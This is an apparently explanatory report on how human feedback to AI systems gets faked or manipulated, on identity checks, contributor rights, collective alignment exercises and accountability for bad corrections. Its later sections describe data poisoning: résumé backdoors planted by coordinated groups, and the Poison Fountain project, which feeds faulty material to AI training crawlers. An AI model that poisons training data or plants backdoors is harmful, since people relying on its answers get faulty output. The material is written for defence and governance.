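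Even simpler bots can ruin a study. *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* describes an international survey of people with Long COVID, conducted in two rounds a week apart. After receiving many fraudulent responses, the researchers closed the survey link, recruited through fewer channels and added questions to check whether answers were valid. They then screened completion times, locations, email addresses and duplicates. They kept 17 percent of first-round responses and 49 percent of second-round responses, though many of the others were merely incomplete. Screening by completion time is risky with this group because fatigue or poor concentration may make an honest patient answer unusually slowly or give up halfway.

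### Bots in a public consultation

From October to December 2023, the UK government asked the public about its plans to phase out smoking and to restrict vapes, including a ban on disposable ones. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that automated programs sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76 percent. The government removed these and analysed the remaining 27,921.

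In October 2026, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the fake responses in the journal *Tobacco Control*, based partly on a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls it the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference in a formal public health consultation. Bot Mutiny's news report *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) says that all but two of the fake responses answered just three questions, and over 99.9 percent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. None contained written comments. If officials had counted every response, 81.3 percent would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but without the fakes, 79.6 percent supported them.

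The government spotted the responses because they didn't follow the route a person would take through the form. Many were duplicates, and they arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses. Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification because the health department did not disclose its exact methods and refused to release the metadata. They also could not tell who was responsible, but they infer from the scale and direction of the responses that the pattern is consistent with earlier tobacco industry campaigns.

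*The Guardian* called the responses "AI bots". According to Bot Mutiny, the study does not identify the technology, and a simple program could have ticked boxes on three questions. An AI model could also have filled in the form's 27 comment boxes, which each allowed up to 300 words. Officials used software to group individuals' comments into themes, so thousands of differently worded comments might have produced convincing themes that no real person had raised.

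The consultation also required people to declare any links to the tobacco industry. The government summarised the views of the 307 respondents who declared links, but did not take those views into account in its decisions. This rule depends on honest answers, and anyone prepared to send thousands of false responses would presumably lie about their links too.

Officials can also mistake real people for bots. In 2019, the Public Good Projects, a public health nonprofit, concluded that nearly 80 percent of 1.29 million tweets about e-cigarettes and tobacco probably came from bots. BuzzFeed News' *A Fight Over Vaping “Bots” Is Blazing While E-Cigarette Bans Loom* reports that a draft gave five accounts as examples. Amelia Howard, a graduate student and vaping advocate, said she knew or had met the people behind at least four of them. The nonprofit replied that it had been looking for automation,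 which could include a real person automatically retweeting certain hashtags. That definition may be reasonable for studying how messages spread, but a consultation that used it would exclude people with genuine opinions.

### What identity checks cost

Instead of looking for fake accounts afterwards, an operator can make them harder to create. The main checks differ in what they cost attackers and honest people:

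| Check | Cost to an attacker | Honest people it may exclude | Loss of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | Low, since attackers can open accounts early or buy old ones | Newcomers | Small |
| Phone number | Usually low, since sellers offer numbers in bulk | People without their own phone | Moderate, since a number can link someone's accounts |
| Payment | The fee for each account | People who can't afford it or have no bank card | Moderate, since payments usually reveal a name |
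| Identity document | High, unless the attacker has stolen documents | People without papers or afraid to show them | High |
| Proof-of-personhood credential | High, unless people sell or lend theirs | People who can't or won't enrol | Small for each vote, but possibly high at enrolment |

A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to show that someone is a real person who hasn't already registered. An issuer checks this once, for example by examining a passport or scanning an iris. The person can then use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing their name. In the best designs, each website sees a different pseudonym, so the website can count each person only once but can't track them across other websites. The user still has to trust the issuer with their passport or iris scan.

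Phone and account-age checks are common because they are cheap. X requires Community Notes contributors to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. Collecting identity documents puts users at risk of a leak even if the operator is honest. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users.

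Whether a check deters an attacker depends on how many accounts the attack needs. Suppose a phone number costs 25 cents and the use of someone's identity costs $30. If everyone in the vaping consultation had answered the question on disposable vape restrictions, an attacker would have needed about 16,500 undetected responses to bring support below half. At one response per account, that would cost about $4,000 with phone numbers and $495,000 with identities. But 300 votes on a chatbot ranking, at five per account, need only 60 accounts, which would cost $15 with phone numbers and $1,800 with identities. A company launching a new chatbot could easily afford either.

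A check can also make results worse by driving away honest people. Suppose 9,000 honest people and 1,000 fake ones would otherwise take part. A check that stops half the honest people and 80 percent of the fake ones lowers the fake share from 10 to about 4 percent. If it stops only 40 percent of the fake ones, the fake share rises to about 12 percent. Bot Mutiny quotes Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos as saying of the consultation that every barrier to bots "also makes it harder for real people to take part".

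The people who leave may also differ from those who stay. An undocumented migrant has good reason not to comment on an AI system that decides who gets benefits if commenting requires showing a passport, but may know more than most people about how such systems fail.

Even a perfect identity check shows only that each account belongs to a different person. It can't show that the person read the answers or wrote the comment, or stop someone from accepting money to vote a certain way. It also doesn't prevent real people from coordinating openly, which operators may not want to forbid, since this includes a patient group asking its members to answer a consultation. Maani and Gilmore cite figures showing that 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to the UK's earlier consultation on plain cigarette packaging came from organised campaigns. An operator can report such responses separately instead of treating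 them as either fraud or independent opinions.

An ordinary login, a cap on votes and a search for coordinated accounts seem to be the most defensible starting point for a public ranking. Stronger identity checks make more sense when a false result could do serious damage, and an operator that uses them should offer another way to take part.

### Manipulation that nobody notices

The known cases of manipulation are probably unrepresentative, because people tend to notice crude attempts. Tay's abuse was public and obscene, and the bots in the consultation skipped most of the form. Maani told *The Guardian* that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". Someone who cast 300 plausible votes for a chatbot over several weeks might leave no obvious trace.

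The UK government said the 90,835 responses were "unambiguously identified" as automated. The other 27,921 may have included less obvious fakes. A few hundred fakes would hardly have changed the result on disposable vapes, which had a large majority, but they would matter much more on a question where real opinion was evenly split.

Operators can estimate what share of fake responses their filters miss by submitting fakes of their own. If the filters catch 60 of 100 test responses, they probably miss about 40 percent of similar fakes, and they may miss a larger share of those made by a more skilful attacker. Operators have to mark their test responses privately so that they can remove them afterwards.

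The number of fake accounts can also be estimated by comparing the results of two detection methods. Suppose one method flags 1,000 fake accounts, another flags 500, and 250 appear on both lists. The second method found a quarter of the accounts on the first list, so if the two methods work independently, its 500 accounts are probably about a quarter of all the fakes, which puts the total at about 2,000. Together the methods found 1,250 and missed about 750. But if the most careful attackers evade both methods, the true number is higher, and the lists can't be used to estimate how much higher.

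An independent poll avoids some of these problems because respondents can't simply volunteer. As background to its proposals, the UK government cited a YouGov poll in which 75 percent of adults in England supported its goal of a smokefree country. In the consultation, 63.2 percent supported raising the age of sale year by year. The questions differed, so the figures needn't match, but strong opposition in the poll would have been a reason to re-examine the consultation responses. Online polls also draw on panels that someone could try to join using Westwood's system, so for important decisions an operator may need to invite a random sample by post or in person.

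## Contributors' rights and accountability for the result

Checks against manipulation take up honest contributors' time, reduce their privacy, and sometimes cause them to lose their accounts. Yet few contributors learn what their feedback achieved. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after the chatbot's release. Of the 152 who had sent written comments, about 17 said that OpenAI had followed up. Nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had dealt with their reason for writing.

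### Studies of contributors

Three quarters of the respondents had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63 percent had compared a regenerated answer with the first one, and 29 percent had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe how the chatbot handled their own task, or report a fault. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harm when it launched ChatGPT.

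Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the chatbot's feedback interface narrows what people say. Users can't discuss their feedback with each other there or revise it after learning more. People who don't use the chatbot can't send any feedback, even if a landlord or employer uses it to make decisions about them. About a fifth of respondents had also shared feedback elsewhere, mainly on social networks, so some of them wanted to discuss it.

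The survey didn't compare two interfaces, so it can't show that the buttons caused this pattern. The sample was also unusual, with more than three quarters of respondents under 35 and 63 percent men. Cooper and Zafiroglu had looked for people who had given feedback, so the high share who had used the buttons is compatible with company logs in which users rate fewer than one message in a hundred.

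Giving feedback can also change what people think of a system. For *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) drew boxes around human faces in 90 photographs, put mistakes in 18 of them, and presented the boxes as the work of software. They had 153 crowdworkers judge whether each photograph was marked correctly. About half also had to correct the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections after every 30 photographs.

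In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who corrected the system's mistakes thought it less accurate and trusted it less, whether it made fewer errors, more errors or the same number over time. The effect was modest, explaining about 5 percent of the variation in trust. The researchers suggest that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable, and that people may have resented the extra work. The corrections were compulsory, so people who choose to make them may react differently.

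Participants whose system improved were also more likely than those whose system stayed the same to believe that it had used their corrections, even though it had used nobody's. An operator therefore can't take contributors' feeling of being heard as evidence that they influenced the system.

### The case for asking communities

Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* that established online communities could give better feedback than isolated raters. Members know what their community is for, can argue about difficult cases, and update their written rules as their views change. The members of OpenAI's developer forum are a community in this sense, but ChatGPT's users are not.

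In one of the paper's examples, researchers build a moderation model for a mental health forum. Removing every post about self-harm would silence people who need support, but removing none would leave dangerous posts online. After discussion, members agree to put warnings on posts about past struggles and remove posts that encourage harm now. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have shown only that some people wanted more removals and others fewer.

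All of the paper's examples, including this one, are hypothetical, so the proposal still needs a direct comparison with ordinary ratings. Zent and colleagues concede that open discussion lets in bad actors and poisoned data, and that someone would have to decide whose contributions count. Active members may also drown out those who mostly read. A community can be as hard on outsiders as a company can, as newcomers to Wikipedia have found.

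Zent and colleagues want communities to be able to refuse. They cite the forum r/changemyview, where researchers had posted AI-generated comments without permission. That forum and r/AskHistorians have since published rules for researchers on matters such as data collection and privacy. Zent and colleagues suggest reading such rules before asking members anything, which saves members time. But moderators may have written the rules without consulting everyone, so reading them doesn't replace asking the people a system would affect.

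### Participation without power

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but keeps control of the decisions. Their example is cities that require public workshops before approving a building project. The experts may hold the workshops and then ignore what people said.

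Sloane and colleagues also argue that much participation is unpaid work. People who identify objects in photographs to prove that they are human may be labelling training data, often without realising it. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative, and compensate people who choose to contribute. Paying for a single thumbs-up makes little sense, since ten seconds at $15 an hour comes to about four cents and the company would need payment details. For such brief feedback, consent and a way to opt out matter more than payment, but someone who writes corrections for hours should be paid.

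Sloane and colleagues see scale as the deeper problem. Companies want to build one product and sell it everywhere, but people's needs differ from one setting to the next, and asking about them takes time and money.

Developers reply that they can't hand over decisions to everyone they consult. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people how its models should behave. A researcher who read participants' comments noticed things that an automated method missed, such as how people wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI says this kind of reading won't work with many more people. It also says individual preferences may not reveal risks to society. For example, a person may reasonably like a political message tailored to a single voter without considering the effect of a million such messages.

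The safety argument is a good reason to let the company veto some proposals, but it doesn't explain why participants should have no part in the final decision. The argument about scale is weaker, because not everyone has to review everything. If 50 randomly chosen participants each judged the final wording of ten proposals, they would produce only 500 judgements. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says such exercises "help keep humanity in control" of AI, which is a large claim for a process in which company staff make the final decisions.

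### Two attempts to consult the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, gave participants more direct influence in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions, then trained a model on the resulting principles. OpenAI instead used people's reactions to chatbot replies to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

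| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English |
| Their task | Vote on statements and add their own | Rank four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain why |
| Who chose the topics | Researchers supplied 21 opening statements, and participants the rest | OpenAI selected the prompts |
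| Who made the final choice | Researchers, using a formula | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| What changed | An experimental model | The Model Spec |

Both samples left out important groups of people. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the American population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which their survey company couldn't track. They excluded people who had neither read about nor discussed generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. People who know little about AI can still be affected by it. OpenAI reached more countries, but about a third of its participants lived in the United States, and everyone had to read the prompts in English.

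Participants in the first project submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. Using criteria they had set in advance, the researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, incomprehensible and irrelevant statements, but tried to reword a statement before rejecting it. They called "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because training on a list of principles couldn't give the chatbot a way to do so. This was a sensible technical decision, but it also removed an opinion about what AI should do.

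They then grouped participants by how they had voted, which produced two groups, and scored each statement:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to pass. Suppose the larger of two groups has 65 percent of participants. If 95 percent of that group and 60 percent of the smaller one support a statement, 83 percent of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.57 and fails. With 86 percent support in both groups, it scores 0.74 and passes.

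*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, because the larger group can't simply outvote the smaller one. But it protects only groups that show up in the voting patterns. Suppose 3 percent of each group use screen readers, and all of them oppose a statement that 90 percent of the other members support. Their opposition would lower agreement from 90 to 87 percent in both groups, and the score from 0.81 to 0.76, so the statement would still pass.

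Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off only so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list, which made the two models easier to compare. They also merged similar statements and reworded the results as training instructions. Because they published the anonymised votes and their code, outsiders can try other cut-offs and see which statements would have passed.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's list in all nine social categories tested, and did equally well at mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed the principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, mentions one principle taken from this research, on respect for disability rights.

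OpenAI measured how often participants agreed with its Model Spec by comparing their rankings of replies with those of an AI model that had read the document. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time, but that figure depends on the model, which had already been trained on data about human preferences. Participants could also write their own criteria for a good reply. Other participants never saw these criteria, as OpenAI explains in a later post, so a good suggestion could not gather support.

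OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It acknowledges that it did not check the final wording with participants. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rules on political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and postponed a decision on erotica for adults.

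The postponed proposal shows why participants need more than an initial report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an erotica feature in October 2025. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the company was retreating from it after problems in testing, including trouble removing references to incest and bestiality. Even if dropping the feature was right, a company that consults people should tell them what became of each proposal, including those it postponed, and why.

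### When dissent looks like an attack

People who can't influence a company through official channels may use their data to put pressure on it. In the #DeclineNow campaign, American couriers for the delivery company DoorDash refused low-paid orders, hoping its software would offer more. Each refusal was implicit feedback. The couriers coordinated their refusals, but the feedback was honest because they didn't want the work at that price.

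In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated strikes against recommendation systems in 2019 and found that they could be effective. But a strike can also remove the strikers' preferences from the data. If 20 percent of raters prefer detailed answers and all of them stop rating, it will look as if everybody likes short ones.

Other protests use the same methods as attacks. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied groups who agree to change their own data. In experiments with freelancers' résumés, a very small group could create a backdoor by adding a hidden signal that taught the software to classify any résumé containing it as the group wished. Workers might use this method to get fairer treatment, or to take jobs from better-qualified people.

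Poison Fountain, an anonymous project that appeared in January 2026, goes further by asking website owners to feed subtly faulty material to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. Its organisers want to damage AI models because they consider the technology a threat to humanity. The project targets web data, but its supporters could also submit false corrections through feedback buttons. Someone who then relied on faulty code from a chatbot would be harmed by a protest they had not agreed to join.

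An operator has good reasons to decide quickly and alone whether feedback is malicious. Waiting for a committee could let a harmful answer reach thousands of people, and publishing the evidence would teach attackers how to avoid detection. The operator may also be legally responsible for the product. But it also has an interest in treating criticism as abuse. For example, if a company owned a chatbot and its warehouse workers organised to mark down answers that praised the company, it would be a poor judge of their motives.

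Blanket decisions can also punish innocent people. Zent and colleagues mention the "hypocrite commits" affair, in which researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed corrections to Linux, an operating system maintained by volunteers and companies, to see whether reviewers would notice. In April 2021, a senior maintainer stopped accepting contributions from the university and proposed undoing many earlier ones. The project's technical advisory board later reported that, of 435 contributions reviewed, 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing.

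The best compromise is to separate the decision about the data from the decision about the person. An operator can hold back suspicious feedback immediately, whatever the motive, if it contains a false claim that could hurt someone. Honest feedback from an organised campaign can stay, perhaps with limited weight. Before closing an account or withholding pay, the operator should tell the person what they are accused of and let someone who wasn't involved in the decision hear an appeal.

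Appeals alone won't reveal most mistakes, because people rarely know that a filter has discarded their ratings. An outside reviewer could also check a random sample of the discarded feedback. In the earlier example, about six in seven flagged messages were good, so a sample of 60 would contain about 51 good ones, enough to reveal the problem.

### Who is responsible at each stage

Feedback often passes through several organisations before it affects anyone. The table shows one workable division of responsibility, which goes beyond what most companies promise today. One company may have several of these roles. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the platform that collects ratings and the developer that trains on them.

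| Stage | What it decides | What it should record | Who should hear appeals | What it should repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | What to submit | Any source for a correction | The platform or annotation firm | Their own mistake, by correcting it |
| Annotation firm | Who gets work and whose answers pass | Instructions, time allowed, checks and reasons for refusing pay | A manager who did not make the decision | Wrongly withheld pay and faulty labels |
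| Platform | Who may take part and which feedback to pass on | The output rated, its version and reasons for removal | A separate reviewer | Wrongly closed accounts and discarded feedback |
| Developer | What to train on and when to release | The feedback used in each version and the test results | A panel with outside members | The model, by retraining or returning to an earlier version |
| Deployer | Where to use the system and when to stop | Complaints, answers and the version that gave them | Staff who can overrule the system | Decisions based on wrong answers, and losses they caused |

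A contributor who makes an honest mistake shouldn't be held responsible for the harm that follows, because the developer chose to train on the feedback and could have checked it. A contributor who lies deserves more blame, but a developer who skipped the checks is still at fault.

The deployer should usually be the first point of contact for someone harmed by a wrong answer, since that person may not know who trained the model. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot said and ordered it to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. A deployer that pays compensation can then try to recover the cost from the developer under their contract.

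### Tracing a bad correction

Suppose tenants in a city have 14 days to challenge a rent increase, and the housing office uses a chatbot to answer their questions. On March 3, a user named Lena submits a correction through the developer's public app that changes the deadline to 30 days. A reviewer at an annotation firm approves it. The developer then has an AI model write 300 practice questions based on the 30-day deadline and uses them to train version 8 of the chatbot, which the housing office adopts on April 1. On May 6, a tenant named Omar learns his challenge is too late and shows the office what the chatbot told him.

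1. The office saves the conversation, with its date and the version of the model. The same day, it replaces the chatbot's answers about deadlines with a link to the official page.
2. The developer asks the question in 50 different ways. Version 7 gives the wrong deadline once and version 8 gives it 41 times. The documents that the chatbot consults are correct, so the error probably came from training.
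3. The developer searches the training data for the wrong deadline and finds the 300 practice questions. Each carries the reference number of Lena's correction.
4. It retrains version 8 without those questions, and the wrong deadline appears in only 2 of 50 answers. This is much stronger evidence than finding the questions, because something else might have changed between versions.
5. The developer puts version 7 back into service while it tests the retrained model further. It tells every organisation that used version 8, since other cities may have the same problem.
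6. The office's logs show that 212 people received the wrong deadline. It writes to the 160 whose addresses it has and publishes a notice for the others.
7. The office accepts late challenges from everyone who received the wrong answer, including Omar.
8. The developer asks Lena where she found the deadline. She had read the rules for a different kind of appeal, which does allow 30 days. She keeps her account.
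9. The annotation firm finds that its reviewers had 20 seconds for each correction, too little to open an official page. It gives them more time and rechecks other corrections about legal deadlines.

Without a reference number on the practice questions, the developer could have deleted them but would never have found Lena or the hurried review. Other mistakes from the same process would have stayed in the data.

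### Privacy and deletion

A record that makes feedback traceable can also expose contributors. Years of ratings may reveal someone's politics, health or religion, even if no single rating does. Community Notes, for example, estimates people's viewpoints from their ratings of notes alone. Annotators could lose work because of a low reliability score, so they should be able to see and challenge their scores.

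The operator can reduce the risk by using one code for the correction and another for the contributor, and storing the key to the contributor's name separately. In Lena's case, the first code is enough to trace the practice questions to her correction, while the second is needed to find anything else she submitted. The operator could keep the first for as long as the model is in use and delete the second after, say, a year. A patient attacker might then avoid being identified, but the operator would also no longer be able to link other contributors' older submissions to them.

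If Lena asked the developer in April to erase her correction, the developer could delete the message and her name, but version 8 would still give tenants the wrong deadline. The 300 practice questions would also remain unless the developer had linked them to her correction.

Retraining without the data is the surest remedy, but it is expensive for a large model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions. With 20 parts, deleting one rating means retraining only one of the 20 models. But if a contributor's 200 ratings are scattered at random, deleting them will almost certainly mean retraining all 20. The developer can avoid this by keeping each person's ratings in one part, but must then know which ratings came from the same person. The method also suits a small reward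 model better than a large chatbot, which developers can't easily replace with 20 separate models.

Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. They take less computation, but the model may still give the unwanted answer to questions the developer didn't test. A company that promises deletion should therefore say whether it deletes the stored feedback, retrains the model, or only changes the model's answers.

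Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum settled a US Federal Trade Commission case over allegations that it had deceived its users, and it had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with their photos. But an ordinary deletion request doesn't automatically give someone the right to have a whole model destroyed.

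### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act directly addresses harmful feedback, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or public benefits. If these systems keep learning after release, paragraph 4 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops," in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a recruitment system might recommend mostly men, receive data showing that employers hired mostly men, and then recommend even more of them.

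Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they work. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. A hacker who alters a training set clearly falls under this rule, but an ordinary user may not, since the company invited that person to give feedback. A cautious developer would guard against data poisoning by either.

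These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay also covers Article 20, which requires developers to correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules, and Article 26, which requires deployers to monitor a system and keep its logs for at least six months.

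Some other European rules protect contributors. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people see their personal data and, in many cases, have it erased. Replacing a name with a code doesn't remove this protection if the company can still link the code to the person. Member states must also write the Platform Work Directive into national law by December 2, 2026. It lets people who work through digital labour platforms ask for a human review of certain automated decisions, such as closing their account or refusing to pay them. The directive should help annotators hired through such platforms, but not users who give a thumbs-up for free.

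The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. MEASURE 3.3 of the framework recommends that organisations set up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and include this feedback when they evaluate the system. This covers people who never use the system and so can't report problems through a feedback button inside a chatbot. The framework is voluntary, so organisations only have to follow it if a contract or another rule requires them to.

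The chatbot in Omar's case only explains deadlines, so it is probably not a high-risk system, and Article 15 would not apply to it even after 2027. MEASURE 3.3 describes the complaints process he needed, but he couldn't use it to force the housing office to provide one. He would have to rely on the city's own appeal rules, or on general law about misleading advice from public bodies.
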